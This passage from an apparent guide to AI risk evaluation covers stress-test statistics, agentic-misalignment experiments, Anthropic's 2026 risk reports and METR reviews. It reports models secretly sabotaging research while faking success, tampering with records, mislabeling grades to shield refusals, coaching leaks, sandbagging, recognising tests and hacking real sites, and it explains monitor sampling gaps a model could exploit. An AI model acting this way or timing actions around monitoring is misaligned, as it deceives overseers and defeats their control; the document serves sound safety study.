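An agent may behave well in one run and badly in the next, so the evaluator must decide how many attempts to count as one test. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI describes tests in which an automated attacker gets n attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. OpenAI's attackers change their strategy in response to the model's answers, so their chances may grow faster.

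The number of attempts an evaluator should count depends on the threat. Someone who plants hostile instructions in a software library can try many versions, so the evaluator should measure whether any of many attempts succeeds. A company that tells an agent it will be replaced isn't trying to make the agent fail, so the failure rate per run is more useful in that case.

### Four failures in simulated workplaces

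The blackmail experiment described earlier comes from a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models from several companies also took harmful actions in scenarios about corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models by writing scenarios, running them with Petri and reading the transcripts. For three of the four failures they report, they then ran a fixed scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 grade the results.

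In the sabotage scenario, an agent works on an AI company's research project and learns that its earlier objections to an experiment have been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it did so secretly, for example by making the experiment do nothing while reporting a successful run. Kimi K2.6 made one secret change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered openly, by pausing the work without authorisation and telling the team. Open interference also disobeys instructions, but the team can correct it much more easily.

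The fraud scenario tests whether an agent goes along with a harmful request. The founder of a failing start-up wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors, and he asks the agent on his laptop to tidy up the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one, while two other models never did. In some runs GPT-5.5 refused, and in others it warned the investors without telling the founder. Lynch and colleagues consider the warning a failure too, because the agent could be wrong about the fraud and can't take the message back.

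The third experiment tested models that grade other models. Each grader read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the graders learned that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would count against the refusals, the error rate fell to 3.3%. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time when it could decline.

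Graders from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important. The result also matters for stress tests because evaluators rely on models to grade thousands of runs. A stricter definition of compliance greatly improved accuracy, and Opus 4.8 then labeled 92.2% of cases correctly.

In the last scenario, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the problem internally, and the leadership told it to drop the matter. After the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors, Opus 4.5 gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her how she could report the problem outside the company and helped her write the message. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to grade such coaching, the most striking behaviour in the scenario,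 so they did not measure how often it occurred. They counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, and six other models did so in one run each. Opus 4.5 never did, partly because the researchers had changed the scenario since the original transcript.

### From a failure to a forecast

A failure shows that the agent can behave this way under the conditions of the test, but not how often it will do so in use. If the coding agent sabotages the script in 30 of 100 runs with the replacement note and the missing logs, the forecast for the company's 100,000 sessions a year depends on how many of them combine the two:

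| Assumption | Such sessions per year | Expected sabotage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Maria: the notices and missing logs are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.15, or about once in seven years |
| Jonas: they tend to occur on the same night | 40 | 12 |
| The company stops logging altogether | 500 | 150 |

All three forecasts use the same 30%. With 100 runs, the true rate for this scenario is probably between about 22% and 40%, a range of less than a factor of two. Maria and Jonas differ by far more than that, so checking the company's records would improve the forecast much more than another thousand runs.

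The real situation may also be milder than the test. If the notice is one file among hundreds and the agent reads it in only a tenth of the sessions, Jonas's 12 cases a year fall to 1.2.

A model can misbehave more often than another in a stress test but less often in ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, compares the UK AISI result with OpenAI's replay of internal coding work, in which Astra received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73). Astra could be better behaved than Sol in routine coding and more dangerous in an unsupervised security test, so a company that uses it for both kinds of work needs both results.

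A pass supports a weaker conclusion than a failure. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 16% in that scenario.

A model can also pass a test because it notices that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Interfering with a model's internal workings may have side effects, so 7% isn't necessarily the true rate, but the original 0% was less reassuring than it had looked. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

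### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Critics object that evaluators write these scenarios to produce bad behaviour. The scenarios give the agent a motive, an opportunity and proof that nobody is watching, and they remove the honest options one by one. Language models are trained on many stories with this plot, so the model may be supplying the expected ending. On this view, the test measures role-play and has little to do with how the model would behave in deployment. Uuk and colleagues raised this possibility about the studies of self-preservation.

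In a UK AISI test, agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. An attack does the same damage whether or not anyone expected it, and if such conditions predictably lead to attacks, a company has good reason to avoid creating them.

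Explaining harmful behaviour as role-play is also only limited reassurance once an agent has real tools, since an agent that deletes a database because it is playing a rebellious machine has still deleted it. The explanation does matter for predicting how often the behaviour will occur. Behaviour that depends on story cues should become rare without them, as it did in one of the self-preservation studies.

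The experiments by Lynch and colleagues give some evidence that the scenarios don't determine the outcome. Ten of the 12 models in the sabotage scenario never interfered secretly, although the researchers had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. The grading experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the stated consequence of the label, and the errors largely disappeared. A model playing a principled AI might show the same pattern, but a developer who used it as a grader would still get wrong labels.

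The researchers can't rule out that Gemini was role-playing. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference. Role-play could also make a model look better than it is, if the model recognises a safety test and plays the trustworthy assistant.

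The objection is a good reason not to treat a stress-test failure rate as a forecast, but the failure may still be real. Evaluators can test the objection by removing the dramatic elements one at a time. If the coding agent still sabotages the script when the notice is a routine entry in a long list of planned changes, role-play becomes a less convincing explanation. If the agent stops sabotaging the script when the settings file no longer mentions logging, the evaluators have learned which condition the company most needs to prevent.

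### Searching until something fails

Evaluators usually find a dramatic failure after trying many scenarios that produced no failures. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but it makes the reported failure rate too high unless they measure that rate separately from the search.

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 versions of the replacement note and runs each one 20 times. If the true failure rate is 10% for every version, there is an 89% chance that at least one version will produce five or more failures. An evaluator who reports only the worst version would then report a failure rate of 25% or higher. New runs of that version would, on average, fail 10% of the time.

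Stopping at the first failure also distorts the result. An agent that fails in 1% of runs might fail on the 5th attempt or the 300th. If evaluators always stop there and divide one failure by the number of attempts, their average estimate is:

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate. For p = 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%, nearly five times too high.

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the evaluators still chose the scenario because it produced failures. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures, and that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were working with. A model may have a low failure rate only because nobody searched for its particular weakness. The researchers want to develop fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any model family.

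The same problem can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's older models did worse than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI notes that this was expected, because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Its tests with attackers that adapt to each model's answers give a fairer comparison.

Evaluators can limit these biases by writing down, before the first run, how many versions they will try, how many times they will run each one and what will count as a failure. They then report the whole search, including the versions that produced no failures. They can let the number of runs vary if the rule for stopping depends on precision. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

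Evaluators with a fixed budget may stop just before they would have found something serious. They can avoid this by exploring freely first and measuring afterwards, as long as they keep the two sets of runs separate. Developers who only want to find and fix faults have no reason to stop early.

For the coding agent, the evaluators might plan for 40 versions of the replacement scenario, with 25 runs each. Suppose that 34 versions produce no sabotage and the worst produces it in 11 of 25 runs, or 44%. They run that version another 100 times, and the agent sabotages the script in 30. They should then report a sabotage rate of 30% in the worst of the 40 versions and no sabotage in 34 of them. When they test the next model, they should rerun the same 40 versions and use the same number of runs to search for new ones, because the old versions may miss the new model's weaknesses.

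## Putting weights on hypotheses about the model

Suppose the company retrains the coding agent after its poor results, and the retrained agent repairs the script honestly in all 40 versions of the replacement scenario. This result fits the hypothesis that retraining removed the tendency to sabotage. It also fits the hypothesis that the agent learned to tell a planted settings file from a real one, and still sabotages 30% of its repairs when the logging really is off.

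The difference matters in the company's 100 unlogged sessions a year. A harmless agent is no more dangerous in those sessions than in any others, but a hidden saboteur will sabotage about 30 repairs a year. An evaluator who gives the hidden saboteur a weight of 2% expects 0.6 sabotaged repairs a year on average, although the company will see either none or about 30. Without at least a rough weight, the evaluator can't tell whether fixing the logging is more urgent than fixing the agent's everyday mistakes.

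### Adding up the hypotheses

The overall risk is a sum over hypotheses about the model:

risk = sum of w(i) × h(i) × f(i) over all hypotheses i

Here w(i) is the weight of hypothesis i, h(i) is the harm the model would do if the hypothesis were true and nothing stopped it, and f(i) is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The harm comes from the scenarios:

h(i) = sum of n(x) × q(x, i) × s(x) over all scenarios x

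Here, n(x) is the number of times scenario x occurs in a year, q(x, i) is the share of runs that end in failure if hypothesis i is true, and s(x) is the damage from one failure. The unlogged sessions contribute 100 × 0.3 × the damage from one sabotaged repair if the agent is a hidden saboteur, and nothing if it is harmless, because q(x, i) is then 0.

An evaluator could list dozens of hypotheses but will usually group them. *Known misalignment* covers unwanted behaviour that testers have already seen, such as reporting unfinished work as finished. *Pervasive misalignment* means unwanted aims that show across a wide range of inputs, while *context-dependent misalignment* means those that show only on particular inputs or in particular situations. The example below uses invented numbers and expresses harm as a multiple of the yearly damage that known misalignment would do without safeguards.

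| Kind of misalignment | Weight | Harm if true | Chance safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.90 |

The weights don't add up to 1 because the agent can have known faults and hidden ones at the same time.

Pervasive misalignment contributes two thirds of the risk, although the evaluator considers it very unlikely. Tripling its weight from 0.002 to 0.006 raises the total from 0.90 to 2.10. Tripling the weight of context-dependent misalignment raises the total only to 1.40, and tripling the chance that safeguards fail against the known faults raises it to 1.00. In this example, the total therefore depends most on the weight of pervasive misalignment, which has the least evidence behind it. The evaluator can measure known faults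 in replays, but nobody has data that could distinguish a weight of 0.002 from one of 0.006.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar sum for "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic first separates three sources of harm: misalignment that arises by itself and causes harm through the eight pathways listed earlier, misalignment that arises by itself and causes harm in some other way, and misalignment that someone deliberately builds into the model.

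It then divides the harm through the eight pathways into harm from known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. The unknown kinds count only if they are severe, meaning they could contribute to one of the pathways. Each kind has three factors: its probability, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic gives verbal ratings to most of these factors and supports the ratings with numbered claims:

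| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it does | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic doesn't rate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. In the invented example, that harm was set at 1,000 and was a factor in the largest term. Anthropic may have thought the harm would obviously be enormous, but without a rating, readers can't tell whether "very unlikely" is unlikely enough.

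The other two sources of harm get one claim each. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk should come from outside the eight pathways. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberate tampering is low, because a capable hidden flaw would be hard to plant undetected and few people would have a motive to try.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi disputes the argument for Claim 7. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared for them, so its defences may work better against them than against a danger nobody considered. On Claim 8, thezvi objects that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse damage than they intended.

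Anthropic thinks its claims make the risk through the eight pathways "very low", but rates it "low" because of its increased uncertainty. thezvi points out that the overall risk can't be "very low" if the risk from tampering is "low", since a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Verbal ratings make such inconsistencies easy to miss. Nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium" here, and there is no rule for multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely".

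### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic gives four arguments for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier Claude models came from similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic also doubts that ordinary training would have such an extreme effect.
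- The particular training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably didn't cause it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment, a broad set of tests for unwanted aims, found no sign of it.

Anthropic considers the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment stronger than the other two, each of which makes pervasive misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can reasonably support a confident conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The clean records of earlier models and the clean assessment of the new ones are both evidence against misalignment only if Anthropic would have noticed a problem.

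Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, supports that assumption. Covert capabilities are the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee the models. In tests, the models were bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

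This dependence also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, pervasive misalignment has a weight of 0.002 and the safeguards have a 0.3 chance of failing, as in the table. If Claim 1 is false, the weight rises to 0.02 because a clean record means less, and the chance of failure rises to 0.9 because the model can evade its monitors. An evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. The risk from pervasive misalignment is then:

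0.9 × (0.002 × 1,000 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9) = 0.54 + 1.80 = 2.34

An evaluator who averages each factor separately gets a weight of 0.0038 and a chance of failure of 0.36, which gives a risk of 1.37. That is too low because the safeguards are most likely to fail in the same cases where hidden misalignment is most likely. The evaluator can avoid this error by giving "covert" and "not covert" separate rows in the table.

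Thezvi rejects Claim 6 for a similar reason. If unknown pervasive misalignment exists, it must have escaped detection in training and testing, so Anthropic would be wrong about a great deal and its safeguards probably wouldn't work as planned. Anthropic itself has limited confidence in this claim. Its case for low risk depends much more on pervasive misalignment being unlikely than on Anthropic's ability to contain it.

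### How often would safeguards fail?

For harms that people can still reverse, Claim 5 depends on a four-step argument. A model that wanted to cause such harm would probably try several times. Many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would detect at least one, and Anthropic could then respond before the harm became catastrophic.

An evaluator can put numbers on this chain. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's monitors reads prompts and responses in a 25% sample of cases from the most common coding set-ups in which a tool call might do something important. Suppose that this were the only monitor and that it recognised half of the harmful attempts it read. It would then catch 12.5% of attempts, and the chance of catching at least one in 10 would be:

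1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 74%

The same calculation with one attempt gives 12.5%, so the argument is much weaker against a model that needs to succeed only once. The argument also assumes that the model can't choose when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the main weaknesses, neither mentioned these gaps. This is mildly reassuring, although a model that planned to use a gap would have a reason not to mention it.

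Detection also requires someone to act on the alarm. Anthropic's monitors feed a second stage that removes common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 flagged sessions a week. Thezvi reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of the tests.

The commentary also cites a recent failure of oversight. In evaluations that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic's models had internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, after similar events at OpenAI. The episode shows that a serious problem can go unnoticed even when the records exist, but it doesn't give a failure rate for Claim 5, because evaluations and internal use have different monitoring.

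### Where pervasive ends and context-dependent begins

Of the two kinds of unknown misalignment, Anthropic expects the pervasive kind to appear during training or evaluation, while the context-dependent kind appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to have missed it. Thezvi objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not being trained or evaluated. Such a model would behave well in nearly every test but badly in much of its real work.

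An evaluator would probably count this model as context-dependent, because the tests missed it, but the harm it could do is closer to that of pervasive misalignment. In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of the context-dependent weight, or 0.01, belongs to models of this kind. If they do 1,000 units of harm and the safeguards have a 0.3 chance of failing, they contribute a risk of 3 instead of 0.05, and the total rises from 0.90 to 3.85 even though the weights haven't changed. The evaluator should therefore group hypotheses by the harm they would lead to, and give a separate row to any that combines a clean test record with widespread harm.

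### The February edition

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had no such sum. It focused on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which would show consistently across a wide range of ordinary use, much like what was later called pervasive misalignment. Anthropic argued that such goals were unlikely given its experience with earlier models and its training methods, and that its alignment assessment had found none. It also argued that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment and had limited ability to reason secretly or complete long tasks. The report then discussed the eight pathways one at a time and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

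The August edition makes it easier to see which factor a piece of evidence affects, and therefore which factor has no evidence. But the February edition gave a rough size for the harm. Anthropic said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. In that example, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half that from the original risk. An evaluator could use an estimate like this for the harm, which the August edition does not rate.

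The February edition also counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as a possible cause of catastrophe, but the August analysis excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Excluding them makes the definition of misalignment clearer, but a company that uses a coding agent also needs to know about accidents. The most likely dangerous hypothesis may be that a well-meaning agent will do something like delete the wrong database, so it should have its own row.

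### What outside reviewers could check

Outsiders can't easily test these weights. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The pilot judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", nearly the same verdict as the February edition's.

METR's May 2026 review of the February edition covered the section on automated research and development, so it doesn't check the weights for misalignment. It is still useful for comparing how much reviewers could see. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and this updated one, which accounts for changes it expected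 Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original because that review assesses the text as METR first received it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October 2026, examines the August analysis of misalignment. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. They expect future reviews to take place under different terms.

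Reviewers who have only the document can check whether its conclusions follow from its claims and whether any factor lacks a rating. To check a weight, they would also need the evidence behind it, including test transcripts and the number of deliberately planted problems that Anthropic's assessment missed.

Anthropic also had Claude review the August assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment without improving their behaviour elsewhere. Claude can help find gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude models have no hidden aims.

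### Updating a weight after a clean assessment

When an assessment finds nothing, the evaluator should put less weight on hidden misalignment. How much less depends on the assessment's *recall*, the probability that it detects a problem if one exists.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 5% weight, called the *prior*, on some form of hidden misalignment. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 50 are misaligned. An assessment with a recall of 0.9 and no false alarms catches 45 of the 50, so 955 models pass, and 5 of those (about 0.5%) are misaligned. If the recall is only 0.3, still with no false alarms, the assessment catches 15, so 985 models pass, and 35 of those (about 3.6%) are misaligned.

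Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers. With a prior of p and a recall of r, the weight after a clean result is:

p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

| Recall | Weight before | Weight after a clean assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |

In the invented example, context-dependent misalignment also had a weight of 5%. If the assessment looked for it with a recall of 0.9, a clean result lowers the total risk from 0.90 to about 0.68. With a recall of 0.3, the total falls only to 0.83. The 0.60 from pervasive misalignment stays the same unless the assessment looked for that too.

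Several weak assessments can lower a weight as much as one strong assessment if they are independent. It takes seven clean results with a recall of 0.3 to match one with a recall of 0.9. If all seven use the same kind of scenario and the model recognises it every time, the last six lower the weight almost no further.

The parts of Anthropic's argument correspond fairly well to the parts of this calculation, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. The arguments from earlier models and from training provide the prior, the alignment assessment provides the clean result, and Claim 1 is a reason to think that the recall is high. So much depends on Claim 1 because if the recall were close to zero, the assessment would leave the prior almost unchanged.

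Evaluators can estimate an assessment's recall by testing it on *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a hidden fault, and counting how many it catches. But these experiments are usually small. If an assessment catches 9 out of 10, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to nearly 1. A clean result would then lower a 5% prior to somewhere between about 0.01% and 2.3%. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, and recall can differ from one hypothesis to another.

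False alarms hardly affect the meaning of a clean result. If an assessment with a recall of 0.9 wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, a clean result still leaves a weight of about 0.6% on misalignment. False alarms matter much more when the assessment flags a model. Of the 1,000 imagined models, it would flag 45 misaligned ones and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have only a 32% chance of being misaligned. The evaluator should investigate a flagged model further before concluding that it has hidden aims.

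### Ranges

An evaluator who chooses a weight of 0.002 may have little reason to prefer it to 0.001 or 0.01, and can use a range instead. If the weight of pervasive misalignment lies between 0.0002 and 0.02, the total in the example lies between 0.36 and 6.30.

A range shows whether the uncertainty matters for the decision. If the company will accept any risk below 10 units, it can go ahead without a better estimate. If its limit is 1, it needs a better estimate first, and it knows which number to work on. With only a single total of 0.90, the agent would have appeared to be just within that limit.

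The ends of a range are also guesses, and ranges widen quickly when several factors are uncertain. Suppose the weight, the harm and the chance of failure could each be three times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, the result is more typically off by a factor of about 7. But the errors may well be correlated, as with Claim 1. A range for hidden misalignment that reflects this uncertainty may therefore be too wide to support any decision, and a company under commercial pressure could be tempted to consider only the lower end.

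### Asking experts for the weights

An evaluator can also ask several experts for their estimates, which is called *expert elicitation*. Typically, each expert answers alone, sees the others' reasons, and can then revise the estimate. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a risk-modelling methodology that breaks a harmful scenario into steps, assigns a number to each, partly from expert judgment, and combines the numbers into an overall estimate. An evaluator could do the same for hidden misalignment by asking separately about the prior, the recall of the assessment and the chance that the safeguards fail.

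Splitting the question into parts makes disagreements easier to understand. Two experts who give very different totals may agree about the model and disagree only about how well the monitors work, which the company can test. The procedure also makes it harder for one confident person, or the team that built the model, to set the weight alone.

However, unlike weather forecasters, experts on hidden misalignment have no track record to check, because nobody has yet counted how many advanced models have hidden aims. Like the teams that list scenarios separately, experts may also agree only because they have read the same papers.

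The evaluator must also choose how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts give pervasive misalignment weights of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.2%, which gives the original total of 0.90. The average is about 1.3%, mostly because of the highest estimate, and gives a total of about 4.1. The median doesn't depend on how high that estimate is. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the answers, and publish all five.

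### Planning for the worst hypothesis

A more cautious evaluator can skip the weights, assume that the worst hypothesis on the list is true, and check whether the safeguards would still work. In the example, this means giving pervasive misalignment a weight of 1, which raises its risk from 0.60 to 300. The company would then have to reduce the chance that the safeguards fail, perhaps by removing the agent's access to the live database.

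This approach doesn't depend on a clean assessment, so a model can't defeat it by behaving well in tests. Some of its questions are also easier to answer. Evaluators can't measure the probability that the agent is a hidden saboteur, but they can instruct an agent to act like one and count how often the monitors catch it. The result still depends on how well the agent imitates a saboteur, and a real one might use methods nobody thought of.

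Worst-case planning can also lead a company to spend its whole budget on an unlikely danger and neglect common ones. The evaluator must still decide which hypotheses to consider, because someone can always imagine a worse one. If the model could deceive every monitor and break out of every restriction, for example, no practical safeguard would work, and the only safe choice would be not to use it. An evaluator who excludes this hypothesis in effect gives it a weight of zero.

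An evaluator can combine weights with worst-case planning by asking how large a weight would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the company can afford only one new safeguard. Tighter access controls would cut the chance of failure under pervasive misalignment from 0.3 to 0.2, and a new monitor would cut the chance of failure under context-dependent misalignment from 0.1 to 0.01. With the original weights, the access controls reduce the overall risk by 0.0002 and the monitor reduces it by 0.000225. The monitor looks slightly better, but the access controls would be better if the weight on pervasive misalignment were above 0.00225 rather than the assumed 0.002.

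Nobody can judge such a weight that precisely, so the calculation isn't a good reason to prefer the monitor. The company could reasonably choose the access controls, because they would prevent far more harm if the worst hypothesis were true.

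## When hidden properties decide which scenarios matter

Evaluators rank their scenarios before they run any tests, but the right ranking can depend on what the tests reveal. How much a situation matters depends on the agent, but Maria and Jonas were only counting how often one arises, so they could argue about the replacement notice without any view of the agent's intentions.

Suppose the evaluators consider two hypotheses about the retrained coding agent. Under hypothesis A, it has no hidden aims and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Under hypothesis B, it acts badly when it thinks no one is watching. A repair counts as a failure if it contains a harmful change that the agent doesn't report. With the logging off, the agent fails by mistake in 1% of repairs under hypothesis A, and it fails in 60% under hypothesis B.

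The company has 100 unlogged sessions a year, so it can expect one failure in them under A and 60 under B. If A is true, an occasional stress test is enough, because these sessions are a tiny part of the year's 100,000. If B is true, the agent does most of its deliberate damage in these sessions, and they matter more than any other scenario on the list.

### A circle of scenarios and weights

If the evaluators give B a weight of 3%, they expect about 2.8 failures a year in unlogged sessions, 1.8 of them from B. With a weight of 4 in a million, they would expect almost none from B. The evaluators therefore need the weight of B to decide how much to test the unlogged scenario, but those tests are one of their main sources of evidence about B. If they start convinced that B is negligible, they will run few such tests, find nothing and stay convinced.

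Even the frequency of a situation can depend on which hypothesis is true. The figure of 100 unlogged sessions comes from records of an older agent. If the new agent is of type B and has permission to change the company's settings, it might make such sessions more common.

Evaluators can sometimes overcome this circularity by starting with a rough weight, testing, revising the weight and testing again, so that a bad starting point gradually matters less. This works only if agents of type A and type B produce different test results.

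### Why repeated runs may not help

Suppose the evaluators run one unlogged scenario ten times and the agent never fails. A type A agent has a 90% chance of ten clean runs (0.99¹⁰), and a type B agent has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is type B falls from 3% to about 4 in a million.

That calculation treats the ten runs as independent. Now suppose that an agent of type B has a 90% chance of recognising the test, and that it then behaves like a harmless agent in every run. Ten clean runs are now likely under both hypotheses, and the weight of B stays at about 3%:

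| Clean results | Weight of B afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 runs of one test that B can't recognise | 0.0004% |
| 10 runs of one test that B recognises with 90% probability | 2.7% |
| 100 runs of that same test | 2.7% |
| 10 different tests, each with a separate 90% chance of recognition | 1.6% |
| 100 different tests, each with a separate 90% chance of recognition | 0.007% |

The extra runs of one test add nothing because they all depend on the same fact, which is whether the agent has recognised it. If it hasn't, the first few runs would probably have exposed it. If it has, the thousandth run will be as clean as the first. With a starting weight p and a chance c that an agent of type B recognises the whole test, clean runs can't push the weight below:

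p × c / (p × c + 1 − p)

Cutting c from 90% to 10% lowers this limit from 2.7% to 0.3%, so a single test that is more convincing can be more useful than any number of repeats of a less convincing one.

The last two rows of the table are optimistic. A hundred scenarios may all use the same simulated tools and evaluator model, so an agent that recognises one may recognise them all. The true figure probably lies between the row for one repeated test and the row for a hundred separate tests.

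Even with a 90% chance of recognition, a failure in the first run would raise the weight of B from 3% to about 18%, because an agent of type A rarely fails.

### The argument from missing evidence

Anthropic's risk reports argue that a model with dangerous hidden aims would have revealed them by now. In the terms of the example, they argue that c is small because the models are bad at covert behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) presents the evidence for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

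Part of the evidence concerns *opaque reasoning*, which leaves no readable trace in the text a model writes before acting. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete. Its weaker claim is that if a topic doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, the model probably isn't working through it in many successive steps. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so the original wording doesn't seem to have contained hidden calculations. The experiment covers only mathematics, and Anthropic accepts that a model may not need many steps to do a job slightly worse than it could.

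A training error also complicates this evidence. In about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's reasoning. That can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected Mythos Preview.

Other tests measure whether the model can keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task during its main job without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. In another test, an investigator model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably protect it. These results suggest that models tend to fail at keeping secrets. But the secret was written in the model's instructions, and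 Anthropic notes that this may make it harder to keep than an aim the model already has.

A dangerous model would also have to judge when it was likely to succeed. When researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of success, it attempted just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded unnoticed in about 35% of attempts. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a second set of tasks. Anthropic concludes that the model can't reliably identify good opportunities, though none of these tasks closely resembles the sabotage that worries the company.

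### Could the model be hiding its abilities?

All of this evidence would be misleading if the model were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. A model with hidden aims would benefit from appearing bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks have risen plausibly with each generation. A sandbagging model would have had to match that trend on purpose. But on two other tests, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, a result Anthropic calls surprising.

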